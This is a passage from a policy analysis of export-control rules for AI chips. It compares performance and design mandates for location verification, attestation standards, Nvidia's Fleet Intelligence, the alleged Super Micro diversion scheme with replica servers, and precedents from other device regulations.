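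AI chips also come from a few sellers, but selling fewer chips overall wouldn't help a vendor meet a limit on the *share* of diversions missed. Avoiding places where chips are hard to locate still could. If landmarks were scarce near northern Malaysia and Nvidia couldn't meet the target there, it might stop selling there. Under a design rule, it could keep selling there as long as its chips ran the required protocol, but BIS would get weak evidence about those chips.

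### Studying first or starting now

In a July 2025 letter, seven industry associations asked for a review before any mandate, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST would work with companies, academics and other agencies. The associations wanted tests in real data centres, because demonstrations under controlled conditions reveal little about how a feature would perform across tens of millions of chips or against owners who cheat.

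The criticism was fair, and nobody has yet published a trial of that kind. But the proposal fits poorly with a demand that vendors be free to choose the mechanism. The letter warned of a "fragmented" and "incompatible" approach, in which vendors all do different things. A NIST standard would fix that by defining a common method, or at least a common format, and BIS might then make the standard compulsory.

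Supporters of the bill answer that smuggling continues in the meantime. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, values the chips smuggled to China in 2024 at $5–7 billion, based on the same chip count as the uncertain CNAS median. FDD Action (2026) cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion in Nvidia chips was smuggled over three months in 2025. In March 2026, the bill's lead sponsors asked the Commerce Secretary to start on some of its provisions before Congress had passed it (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026).

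The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software and firmware methods are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. But the hardware needs more research, so the think tank proposes using pings for now, mainly to deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips.

Companies that sell tracking technology also support the bill. In February 2026, ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to pass it and build on existing location technology, and six tracking companies backed it in a June letter reported by NBC News. These companies would gain customers from a mandate. Their support is evidence that vendors could buy a method instead of inventing one, but not that the method would stop a smuggler.

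Whether to wait depends partly on how permanent the first method would be. Suppose a method available now would stop a share *q* of diversion. A study lasting *T* years would produce a method that stops an additional share *g*, and vendors would use that method for *L* years. If the first method could never be replaced, waiting would prevent more diversion only if

*g* × *L* > *q* × *T*

If the present method stopped 30% of diversion, a one-year study would have to raise that share by more than 10 percentage points in each of the following three years to justify the delay. If BIS could replace the first method when the study ended, starting now would prevent more diversion whatever the study found. This comparison leaves out false alarms and any security flaws that a hurried feature might introduce, which are the best remaining reasons to test first. A pilot in a few countries would limit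 both risks while NIST did its work.

### Cheap methods, unclear targets and small vendors

Vendors that are free to choose may pick the cheapest method that passes. Suppose one method costs $10 per chip each year and misses 5% of diverted chips, while another costs $12 and misses 1%. If BIS allows 5%, a vendor will choose the $10 method. Among 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are diverted, the better method would cost an extra $200,000 and catch 40 more diverted chips. BIS might consider $5,000 for each additional chip caught worthwhile given the price of an H100, but the vendor would have to pay it and would get none of the benefit.

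A vague performance rule can produce less experimentation than a clear one. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objected that the original bill would burden legitimate companies with regulatory ambiguity and false positives. The June 2026 text still doesn't define "reliable". If a vendor sees a 20% chance that BIS will reject its method and force it to spend $50 million on a replacement, its expected loss is $10 million. It would rationally pay up to that much more for a method that BIS had already approved, even if its own was just as good. Numerical targets and a published test would reduce that risk without naming a method.

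Even with clear targets, a small vendor may prefer a prescribed method. If developing and proving a method cost $5 million, a start-up that exported 5,000 chips would pay $1,000 per chip, while Nvidia could spread the same sum over millions. The start-up could license a method from a competitor or buy one from a tracking company, but it would still have to show that the method worked on its own hardware. A free, published protocol with a ready-made test would spare it most of that expense, so the freedom to choose a method, which Nvidia values, could put its smallest competitors at a disadvantage.

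## What verifiers need in common

When each vendor chooses its own method, verifiers have to learn all of them. BIS could hire engineers to study Nvidia's and AMD's systems, but a small auditing firm or a foreign ministry might not be able to. Verifiers therefore want vendors to agree on the parts of a check that an outsider has to handle, even if the rule lets each vendor decide the rest.

### One check from challenge to decision

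Suppose an auditor in Kuala Lumpur wants to check a chip that its owner declares to be in Johor. The auditor works for neither the owner nor the vendor.

The check starts at a landmark server in Singapore. The auditor needs access to that server, and the chip has to respond to it. If Nvidia's chips responded only to Nvidia's servers, the auditor would have to ask Nvidia for the measurements.

The reply also has to be fresh, and the auditor can confirm this if it chose the random number in the challenge. If a vendor's chip signed the time on its internal clock instead, the auditor would need a second procedure to catch old replies.

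The reply is a string of bytes, and the auditor must know which bytes hold the chip's identity, the firmware fingerprint and the signature. If the vendor keeps this format secret, the auditor can only run the vendor's own program and accept its result.

The auditor checks the signature by following the certificates back to the vendor's root certificate. This requires an authentic copy of the root certificate and a way to learn whether the vendor has revoked any certificate in the chain, perhaps because a key leaked. Even with a common format, the auditor must do this for each vendor, because each has its own root.

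The auditor can use the firmware fingerprint only by comparing it with reference values, the vendor's list of fingerprints for genuine firmware. The list changes with every firmware update. If a vendor updated 50,000 chips overnight and published the new values a week later, the auditor would wrongly flag all 50,000 in the meantime.

Last, the auditor compares the reply time with the limit for that landmark and reports to BIS. If one auditor sends "pass", another a latitude and longitude, and a third a maximum distance, BIS can't combine the results or tell whether all three answered its question. The report should also give the reason for any failure, because a missing reply and a late one call for different follow-up.

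### Forty integrations or thirteen

Eight verifiers, such as BIS, three auditing firms and four foreign governments, might need to check chips from the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). If each designer has its own interface, each verifier must write and maintain software for all five, which makes 5 × 8 = 40 integrations. With a common interface, each designer writes software to produce the shared format and each verifier writes software to read it, which makes 5 + 8 = 13 integrations.

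For *V* vendors and *W* verifiers, the common interface saves

*VW* − (*V* + *W*) = (*V* − 1)(*W* − 1) − 1

integrations, or 27 in this example. The difference grows as new parties join. Without a common interface, a start-up selling its first 5,000 chips abroad would need eight verifiers to write software for it, and some of them might not bother.

Software developers already face this problem on a small scale. NVFlare's *Confidential Computing* describes how NVFlare, a program for training AI models across several organisations, attests the participating machines. NVFlare has separate modules for AMD processors, Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Microsoft's Azure containers.

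An intermediary could also reduce the number to 13 by learning all five formats and sending every verifier the same kind of report. But the verifiers would have to trust the intermediary, which might still depend on the vendor. For example, Intel's commercial attestation service, Trust Authority, can cover a server containing an Nvidia GPU, but it sends the GPU evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which compares it with Nvidia's reference values.

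The count gives every integration equal weight, but software for Nvidia's chips would cover far more machines than software for any other company's. Huawei is also unlikely to adopt an interface designed for American export controls.

### The standards that exist

Engineers have already standardised much of attestation, mostly for purposes other than export control.

| Standard | Published by | What it covers |
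|---|---|---|
| RFC 9334 | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | The roles in an attestation and the messages between them |
| Entity Attestation Token (EAT), RFC 9711 | IETF | A signed format for statements about a device |
| Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) | DMTF, a hardware-management standards body | How a component in a computer sends certificates and signed measurements |
| Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) | Trusted Computing Group (TCG) | How a chip derives its keys from a built-in secret and its firmware |

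RFC 9334, published in 2023, separates the device that produces evidence from the verifier, which appraises it, and the relying party, which acts on the result. The vendor can supply certificates and reference values without doing the appraisal. If BIS received only a "pass" or "fail" from Nvidia, BIS would be a relying party and Nvidia would be the verifier. The RFC describes an architecture but doesn't prescribe a message format, so two vendors could both follow it and still produce evidence that the same software can't read.

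The token format fills part of that gap. An EAT is a signed list of labelled statements, which can include the verifier's random number, a device identifier, and a latitude and longitude with an error margin. Most of the statements are optional. Under the standard, each community of users should write a profile specifying which are compulsory, and BIS or NIST would have to do that for exported chips.

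SPDM works inside the server, where the host computer sends a component a request containing a random number and the component returns signed measurements of its firmware and settings. Nvidia's H100 uses SPDM messages for its attestation report, and NRAS returns its result as an EAT, so a verifier that supports both standards can read much of Nvidia's evidence. But SPDM lets vendors define what many of the measurements mean. An auditor could extract the value of the twelfth measurement and still need Nvidia's documents to learn what it measures and what the value should be.

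DICE is about how the chip makes its keys. At start-up it computes

*k*₁ = H(*k*₀, *f*₁)

where *k*₀ is a secret fixed in the hardware, *f*₁ is the fingerprint of the first piece of firmware to load, and H is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The chip derives its signing key from *k*₁ and repeats the calculation for each further layer of firmware. If someone alters the firmware, *f*₁ changes, *k*₁ changes with it, and the chip can no longer sign with its old key. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have worked together on Caliptra, an open-source design for a chip's security core that uses DICE. A rule that required DICE would prescribe part of the chip's inner mechanism, so it would go well beyond an interface standard.

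None of the four specifies how a distant landmark should time a reply, how much computing time to deduct, or which landmarks qualify. A location rule needs these terms most, and BIS would have to write them or find someone else to write them.

### What a common format leaves open

Nvidia already uses a kind of interface standard in its published requirements for the cloud companies that supply it with computing capacity (Nvidia, 2026). It judges compliance by whether a supplier achieves the "required outcome". A supplier may rate the severity of breakdowns on its own scale, as long as it documents how its levels correspond to Nvidia's four. If one of the supplier's levels spans two of Nvidia's, the more severe one applies.

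A chip rule could work the same way. Each vendor would keep its own method but translate the result into a shared message format, choosing the more cautious result when the evidence is unclear. For location, the vendor would report the largest distance consistent with the evidence.

The message should contain both the measurement and the conclusion. Suppose a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in 15 milliseconds. That rules out Hainan if the verifier assumes the signal travelled at the speed of light in fibre, but not if it assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, and two verifiers could reasonably choose differently. Each can do its own calculation if the message gives the 15 milliseconds and identifies the landmark, but they have to accept someone else's choice if it contains only the statement "outside China". The landmark should sign the time, since it measures it, and the chip should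 sign the random number.

Evidence in a shared format can still vary in strength. Two vendors could each send a message with a valid signature and a location in Johor, with a stated error margin of 50 km. One vendor calculated the location from timed replies to independent landmarks, while the other copied it from a form filled in by the data centre's owner. Software that reads only the signature and coordinates would accept both. Checking the error margin wouldn't distinguish them, because it describes the location's precision only if the source is honest. The format therefore needs a compulsory field for how the location was obtained and who measured it, so that BIS can reject evidence from methods it doesn't accept.

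### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's tool for data-centre owners, Fleet Intelligence, is the closest thing to such a system in commercial use. In December 2025, Nvidia called the service optional and said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies abroad that rent out AI chips. It said the purpose was to let customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

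This condition is a private design rule, because a cloud company in Malaysia has to run Nvidia's tool and could not satisfy the condition with a different method of the same accuracy. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia did not give a start date, list the affected chips, or explain what would happen to a company that refused. Some of its partners seem willing to use the tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a hub in Malaysia, who would adopt it if it helped his customers get approval to buy GPUs.

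The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent can't change the server's settings, and its code is public, so a customer can inspect what it sends. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists more than 40 kinds of information about each machine, including the GPU's serial number, its firmware version and the machine's public internet address. The agent also reports power draw, memory use and how busy the chip's arithmetic units are. A location check needs only a few of these items. The rest could help an auditor meter usage, and for the same reason a foreign customer might not want an American company to hold them.

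The attestation works much like the auditor's check, except that Nvidia fills nearly every role. According to Nvidia's technical introduction to the tool, the agent obtains measurements from the GPU, signed under certificates that lead back to Nvidia's root. The agent sends them to NRAS, which compares them with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

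Fleet Intelligence's attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two most recent generations. Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, can run the agent without attestation, so for them the service relies on what the software reports. The limit lies more in the tool than in the chips, since NVFlare can attest an H100 in confidential-computing mode, a setting that protects data from the machine's operator. Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, by contrast, limits Fleet Intelligence's attestation to systems that are not in that mode. Nvidia has not published how many of the roughly 100,000 GPUs on the service are Hopper chips.

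A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is official, but not where the GPU is. The documents describe weaker evidence of its location. An internet address gives a rough location, but a server can reach the service through a proxy, a relay that may be somewhere else. Operators can also label each machine with a "compute zone", such as a country or a data centre. Nvidia's *Usage* says the label is optional and chosen by the operator, so an operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Johor".

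Timing would be much better evidence of location. In December 2025, The Standard reported that an Nvidia official had described software that would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The published list of what the agent collects doesn't include this delay, but Nvidia could time the replies at its own end. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't specified how it will verify location during audits. Until it does, BIS can't judge whether the requirement would catch a determined smuggler or mainly record what customers declare.

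The form of the final report matters too. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes an early version of the service in which the customer could download its inventory as a CSV file, a plain table that anyone can edit. If BIS received only that file, it would have to trust the customer not to have deleted or added a row. BIS could ask for Nvidia's copy, but according to the guide, the customer also decides how long the service keeps data. The default is 365 days, while American export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years.

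### What an outsider could confirm without trusting Nvidia

A government with Nvidia's public root certificate, its own landmarks and the data centre's cooperation could answer some questions alone but would need Nvidia for others.

| Question | What the government needs | Must it trust Nvidia? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the holder of this key answer my challenge? | The public key and its own random number | No |
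| Was the holder of the key within a certain distance? | Its own landmark | No |
| Is the key inside a genuine Nvidia chip? | Nvidia's certificate | Yes, in most cases |
| Is the firmware an official version? | Nvidia's reference values | Yes |
| Is the official firmware harmless? | The source code, and proof that the chip runs it | Yes, unless Nvidia provides both |
| Has every chip replied that should have? | A full list of the chips sold | Partly |

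A government could reduce its dependence on the certificate by inspecting chips when they arrive and recording each one's public key. It could then check later signatures against keys it had already matched to physical chips. It would still have to trust that no one had a copy of the private key. Fingerprinting the chip would avoid that problem, but the technique isn't ready yet.

For smuggling, the most important question is whether any chips are missing. Fleet Intelligence shows the machines a customer has enrolled, and the customer can stop a machine from reporting by removing it with a single command. A smuggled chip would probably never be enrolled. To notice its absence, BIS needs a list of the serial numbers sold to each customer, and Nvidia and its distributors hold most of that information. At Megaspeed, a perfect check of the processors Nvidia counted would not have found the about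 50,000 that were missing.

BIS can accept a good deal of dependence on Nvidia because it has the legal power to demand the company's sales records and punish false statements. Jensen Huang conceded in his testimony to the Senate committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). But Nvidia has a commercial interest in a low count of diverted chips, so BIS would want to test some of the company's results independently.

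A rival state has no such power. If China wanted to confirm the location of Nvidia chips in an American data centre, for instance under a future agreement between the two governments, it would have to consider that Nvidia might issue certificates for chips that don't exist, or sign firmware that returns false results. The United States would have the same doubts about Huawei's certificates. A common format would let each side read the other's evidence, but each would still want its own landmarks and some physical inspection.

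A government that cares about only a few sites can afford its own landmarks, which cost about $25,000 a year each. But if eight verifiers each built a worldwide network, they would together spend $20 million to $100 million a year, based on IAPS's estimate for one such network. They could instead share most of the landmarks and keep a few private ones to test whether the shared results have been falsified.

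A government that depends on Nvidia's service also can't complete a check while the service is down. Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* lists three cloud services that a remote check relies on: one appraises the evidence, one supplies reference values, and one reports whether certificates are still valid. An outsider that ran its own appraisal would still need current data from the other two.

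Parts of Fleet Intelligence are already open to outsiders. The agent's licence allows anyone to copy and modify the code, and Nvidia has published the specification of the interface that other programs use to query the service. The instructions for the agent mention "switching to a different backend". An auditor could in principle run a compatible service and receive the data directly, but only from customers who agreed to send it.

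### Objections to a common interface

Critics of design rules can object that an interface also freezes technology. If BIS required every message to include a signature from a key stored in the chip, chipmakers could not replace the key with fingerprinting, even though the performance rule was meant to leave that choice open. A format tied to one type of signature would also cause problems if mathematicians found a way to break that type.

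Drafters can use version numbers and optional fields to make a shared format fit different methods, but both have drawbacks. Chips stay in use for years, so verifiers would have to keep reading old versions or lose the ability to check older chips. While they accept an old version, an attacker can try to make a newer chip use it and exploit its weaknesses. If vendors put their most useful evidence in optional fields that only they document, each verifier would still have to write separate software for each vendor. It is probably best to standardise the few items that any method must produce, such as the chip's identity, the challenge, the measured time and the method used, and to let the proof of identity vary.

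The other objection is that Nvidia is so dominant that interoperability hardly matters. With one vendor and eight verifiers, separate interfaces require eight integrations and a common one requires nine. With Nvidia and AMD, the vendors that a mandate on exports would mainly affect, separate interfaces require 16 and a common one requires 10. Avoiding six integrations is useful but might not justify years of work in a standards committee, and BIS could cover most exported computing power by learning Nvidia's system alone.

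AMD could also adopt Nvidia's published format, which would give verifiers a common interface without any mandate. But Nvidia could change the format whenever its own products required it, and AMD and the verifiers would have to follow.

The number of integrations is a poor guide to what a dominant vendor should have to share. If one company supplies most of the chips and also appraises the evidence, a mistake or omission by that company affects most of what BIS knows. BIS could address this without waiting for a common standard by requiring Nvidia to publish reference values before it releases new firmware, let its chips respond to landmarks that BIS approves, and hand over the serial numbers of the chips it exports.

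## Weak implementations and shared flaws

Even if BIS had Nvidia's serial numbers and its own landmarks, it would depend on the feature inside the chip. A performance rule leaves the quality of that feature to the vendor, whose version may pass BIS's test but fail against real smugglers. A design rule avoids this problem if the prescribed method is good, but any flaw in the method will be in every vendor's chips.

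### Complying on paper

A vendor can pass a test by preparing for little else. If BIS tries out a location method at 20 known sites, the vendor can rent landmarks beside those sites and do far better there than elsewhere. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to recognise an emissions test, but a chip vendor's engineers will tune a method to the trial without meaning to if they fix whatever went wrong in the last one.

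Retakes have a similar effect. If BIS stages 50 diversions and lets a vendor miss at most 5% of them, the vendor can miss two. A method that misses 10% of diversions on average has about an 11% chance of passing by luck. If the vendor may try ten times, with new diversions each time, its chance of passing at least once is 69%. BIS could prevent this by counting every attempt.

High scores can also come from tests in which nobody cheats. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 governance mechanisms, including software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. The software identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. It would therefore already pass a rule that required only 95% accuracy, even though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

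A vendor can also build the minimum that the wording allows. A usage-metering rule might require each chip to record how many operations it performs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, and adapting them would be the cheapest way to comply. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and they are accessible through firmware. The Chip Security Act also leaves room for minimal compliance. MIT Technology Review considers pings the hardest of the listed mechanisms to evade, according to Infobae, but a company attestation or a yearly audit could satisfy the act if the Secretary accepted it.

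Many rules let companies report on themselves. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on AI developers' own figures for the computing power used in training, and Ansari found that none had an independent technical way to check those figures. Nvidia's plan for its foreign cloud customers has the same weakness. The company will both run the software check and inspect sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The number of GPUs covered shows how widely customers use the software check but, as TecnoAndroid points out, not how well it detects diversion.

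A vendor can certify a feature in good faith and still be wrong, because its engineers tend to look for the failures they had in mind when they designed it. Security researchers have compromised attestation on commercial hardware since the start of 2025, so a verifier shouldn't treat a lack of reported flaws as evidence that a feature has none.

### Dummy servers

As quoted by Rehman, the version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lists periodic on-site audits as one possible mechanism. A criminal case over servers built by Super Micro suggests how such an audit can confirm a false result.

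In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

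When Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled a rented warehouse with nonworking replica servers. In all, they made thousands of replicas available for inspection, and they reused some for a later visit by the Commerce Department. Before that visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker allegedly loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas.

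*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it seem the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

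Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

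A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the company's compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme. The holds, however, suggest that it suspected something. If the allegations are true, an inspector who recorded the serial numbers would have found the expected numbers on the wrong machines, so the audits could have turned a justified suspicion into false reassurance.

A design rule that required an annual audit and a serial-number check would have counted such a visit as compliance. A performance rule would have done no better if BIS had approved audits after trials at warehouses with honest operators. To find the weakness, BIS would have needed a trial in which the host tried to fool the inspector.

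Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works, examine labels for tampering, and check the credentials of the people they meet against names submitted in advance. They also suggest a stronger check, in which the inspector uses serial numbers only for screening, then requests a cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip. A replica without a working chip can't produce one. The inspector would first have to isolate the server from outside networks so that a chip elsewhere couldn't supply the attestation.

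The inspector wouldn't have to test every machine. If a share *f* of the servers are dummies and the inspector picks *k* at random, the chance of missing all the dummies is about

(1 − *f*)^*k*

When nearly every server is a dummy, one or two tests are enough to find one. For a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy, the inspector needs 29 tests if 10% of the servers are dummies and 299 if 1% are.

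A location ping would probably have raised suspicion earlier, because servers in storage don't reply. With a 60-day deadline for the first reply, chips exported by mid-May would have had to reply by mid-July, a month before the August audit. The buyer could still have said that it hadn't installed them yet, and someone would have had to open the boxes to check.

Inspections also cover only what the owner chooses to show. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) heavy reliance on inspecting individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to judge each country on a much broader range of information. For chips, an inspector might check whether a building could hold all the servers its tenant had bought. If prosecutors are right, the false leases were an attempt to evade that kind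 of check.

### When smugglers choose the vendor

If one vendor's feature is weak, every smuggler has a reason to seek out that vendor's chips. Suppose three vendors' features detect 95%, 90% and 40% of diverted chips, an average of 75%. Smugglers who took 1,000 chips in equal numbers from each vendor would get 250 past the checks, but they would get 600 past if they took all 1,000 from the third vendor.

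In general, the overall detection rate is

*s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + *s*₃*d*₃

where *d* is each vendor's detection rate and *s* is its share of the *diverted* chips. Smugglers control those shares. An official report would more likely use each vendor's share of sales, which can be very misleading. If the three vendors made 80%, 15% and 5% of exports, the report would give a detection rate of 91.5%, while the rate for smugglers who had moved to the third vendor would be 40%. Raising the first vendor's rate from 95% to 99% would do nothing to stop them, but raising the third's from 40% to 80% would cut the missed chips from 600 to 200.

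The calculation assumes that the third vendor has enough chips to steal. If smugglers could take only 200 from it and took the other 800 from the second vendor, they would get 120 of the 200 and 80 of the 800 past the checks. The overall detection rate would then be 80%, which is higher than the simple average.

It also assumes that the chips are interchangeable. Software written for Nvidia's chips often needs changes before it runs on another vendor's, so buyers may pay less for the alternative. But the smuggler keeps 60% of the third vendor's chips and only 5% of the first's. If the smuggler gained nothing from detected chips, the third vendor's chip would be the better choice unless it was worth less than a twelfth as much as the first vendor's.

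Detection often does smugglers limited harm. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would let officials learn where a chip is but not switch it off. A buyer in China could go on using a detected chip, although the reseller might lose its supplier or face prosecution. Smugglers with little to lose would choose the best chips, whatever the detection rate.

The same reasoning applies within a single company and across countries. Fleet Intelligence can't attest Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H200, so a smuggler who feared detection would have a reason to prefer them. If BIS accepted audits in one country and required pings in another, smugglers might place their orders in the country with audits.

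A limit that every vendor had to meet separately would keep the third vendor out if its test score matched its performance in use. The vendor might stay in under a rule without figures, such as the June text, or if it tuned its method to the test. A design rule narrows the gap between vendors but doesn't close it, because two companies can run the same protocol and one can still protect its keys better than the other.

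### One design or five

If BIS prescribed one complete design and vendors built it equally well, smugglers would have no weak vendor to choose. They might still find a flaw in the design. Assume that any design has a 10% chance of a serious break over some period, and compare one design on every chip with five independent designs that each cover a fifth of the chips. The chance that at least one of the five breaks is

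1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

| | One shared design | Five independent designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that smugglers have at least one open route | 10% | 41% |
| Chance that every chip is vulnerable at once | 10% | 0.001% |
| Average share of chips that are vulnerable | 10% | 10% |

Using five different designs instead of one shared design makes it about four times as likely that at least one design fails, but extremely unlikely that they all fail. The average share of vulnerable chips stays the same. The shared design is safer against a smuggler who needs only a few thousand chips and can use any vendor's, because one vulnerable design is enough for that smuggler. A government that mainly feared losing track of every chip at once would prefer five designs.

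These numbers assume that every design gets equal scrutiny. A single design would attract more attackers, because one break would open every chip, but it would also attract more defenders. Its chance of being broken would have to rise from 10% to 41% to match the five designs' chance of leaving at least one open route. If reviewers had to divide their time among five designs, each might have a 15% chance of being broken instead of 10%, raising the chance of at least one open route to 56%.

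The designs probably would not fail independently either. Vendors buy parts from the same suppliers and use the same published code, and four large companies worked together on the Caliptra security core. Suppose that half of each design's risk came from a part shared by all five, which had a 5% chance of being vulnerable. The chance that at least one design was vulnerable would fall to about 28%, but the chance that all five were vulnerable would rise from one in 100,000 to one in 20.

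If chips are not interchangeable, a break in an unpopular design matters less. Nvidia's dominance is the extreme case. With 90% of exported chips from Nvidia and 2.5% from each of four others, the 41% divides into two parts:

- a 10% chance that Nvidia's design breaks, which makes at least 90% of the chips vulnerable;
- a 31% chance that Nvidia's design holds and at least one of the others breaks, which makes at most 10% of them vulnerable.

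The chance of a near-total failure is therefore 10% whether BIS prescribes a single design or lets every vendor choose. In a market where one company's choice of design already puts all the chips at risk together, that shared risk is a much weaker argument against a mandate.

If new firmware can fix a flaw in a shared design, every vendor can use the same repair. A hardware flaw lasts much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Under a level 5 rule, vendors might also have to wait for BIS to amend the specification before shipping a replacement.

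A drafter can also concentrate risk inside the chip. Ansari compares a design that puts enforcement in one "guarantee processor", sealed in a protective case, with another that spreads it across thousands of small blocks. The sealed processor is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. The blocks provide redundancy, but each is physically exposed, and a logical error copied into all of them would defeat that redundancy.

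### What outside testers can add

Independent tests could catch many of these failures before smugglers did. What the testers would do depends on the form of the rule.

| Form of rule | What outsiders can test | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Performance rule | Each vendor's results in staged diversions and attacks | Flaws that need knowledge of the design |
| Design rule | The named method once, in depth, then each vendor's version | Mistakes peculiar to one vendor's version |
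| Interface standard | How every vendor's system handles old or forged messages | False data in a correct format |
| Safe harbour | The approved method in depth, and alternatives against the same target | New attacks on the approved method after its review |

A design rule would cost less to review. At an illustrative $1 million per thorough review, reviewing five methods would cost $5 million, while reviewing one shared method would cost $1 million plus a smaller amount to check each version of it. CBO (2026) expected the whole bill to cost $12 million through 2031. But BIS would have to pay for the thorough review before naming a method. If it paid only to check whether chips followed the specification, every chip could pass and still be insecure.

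A performance rule has a different advantage, which is that the test can resemble what smugglers do. Testers could buy chips through ordinary resellers instead of accepting samples prepared by the vendor. They could also choose trial sites that the vendor doesn't know about and keep staging diversions after approval. The budget for the test's attackers should reflect how much BIS wants it to cost to defeat the method. These precautions would make it hard for vendors to tune a method to the test.

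Testers need to be independent as well as skilled. A laboratory that the vendor chooses and pays has a commercial reason to be lenient. BIS could instead assign laboratories and charge every vendor the same fee. Laboratories should report serious flaws to BIS and the vendor at the same time, since thousands of vulnerable chips may already be abroad. BIS would have to set up a scheme to accredit these laboratories or do the testing itself.

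Secrecy limits all of this. A tester without circuit diagrams or source code can observe how a chip behaves but may never think to try the input that makes it fail. To see how much this matters, let *f* be the chance that a design has a serious flaw and *s* the chance that a review finds the flaw if it exists. After a review that finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there is

*f*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *fs*)

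If *f*, the chance of a serious flaw, is 50% and a review with full documents finds 80% of such flaws, a clean report lowers that chance to about 17%. If a review without documents finds only 20%, a clean report lowers it to 44%, which is hardly better than no review. Both reports would read "We found no serious flaws", so BIS should require testers to state what they could see.

Vendors have a legitimate reason to keep their design documents secret, because competitors would like to see them. A laboratory could read them under a confidentiality agreement, but other researchers couldn't check its conclusions. The Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s, met distrust partly because its algorithm was secret and most researchers couldn't check it. A foreign government would probably want more evidence than a report from a laboratory approved by the US government.

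Publishing the design of only the parts that handle keys and signatures would be a reasonable compromise. Ansari notes that one group of researchers recommends an open-source security core, such as Caliptra or OpenTitan, for the guarantee processor. Anyone could study the published design, and Nvidia could keep secret the circuits that make its chips fast. Testers would still have to take some chips apart to confirm that the manufactured chips matched the published design.

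Ansari argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, as in IAEA verification, rather than absolutely tamper-proof. A tester would then check whether an attack leaves marks that an inspector would notice. To do this, the tester has to know what an untouched chip looks like inside, and the vendor holds the drawings that show it.

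## How other device mandates were written

For many other devices, regulators have chosen whether to require a result or prescribe a method, and some of those rules are old enough to have a track record. The closest comparison is between the American and European rules for recording truck drivers' hours, which serve the same purpose in very different ways. This section also covers two rules for phone companies and two well-known failures. How well a case applies to AI chips depends on who had a reason to cheat, whether outsiders could measure the result, and how many suppliers there were.

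| Case | Form of the rule | Who had a reason to cheat | Could outsiders measure the result? | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US truck logs | Functions and a fixed data format, self-certified | Owners, drivers and some suppliers | Partly, by comparing logs with other records | Hundreds of registered models |
| EU truck logs | Named components, approved before sale | Owners, drivers and some workshops | Partly, in roadside checks | A few |
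| Emergency-call location | Accuracy figures | Carriers, to save money | Yes, with test calls | A few national carriers and many small ones |
| Wiretap capability | Required capabilities, with a safe harbour | Carriers, to save money | Yes, with a test wiretap | Many carriers, few equipment makers |
| Diesel emissions | Limits on pollutants | The carmaker | Yes, with equipment on the exhaust pipe | Many carmakers |
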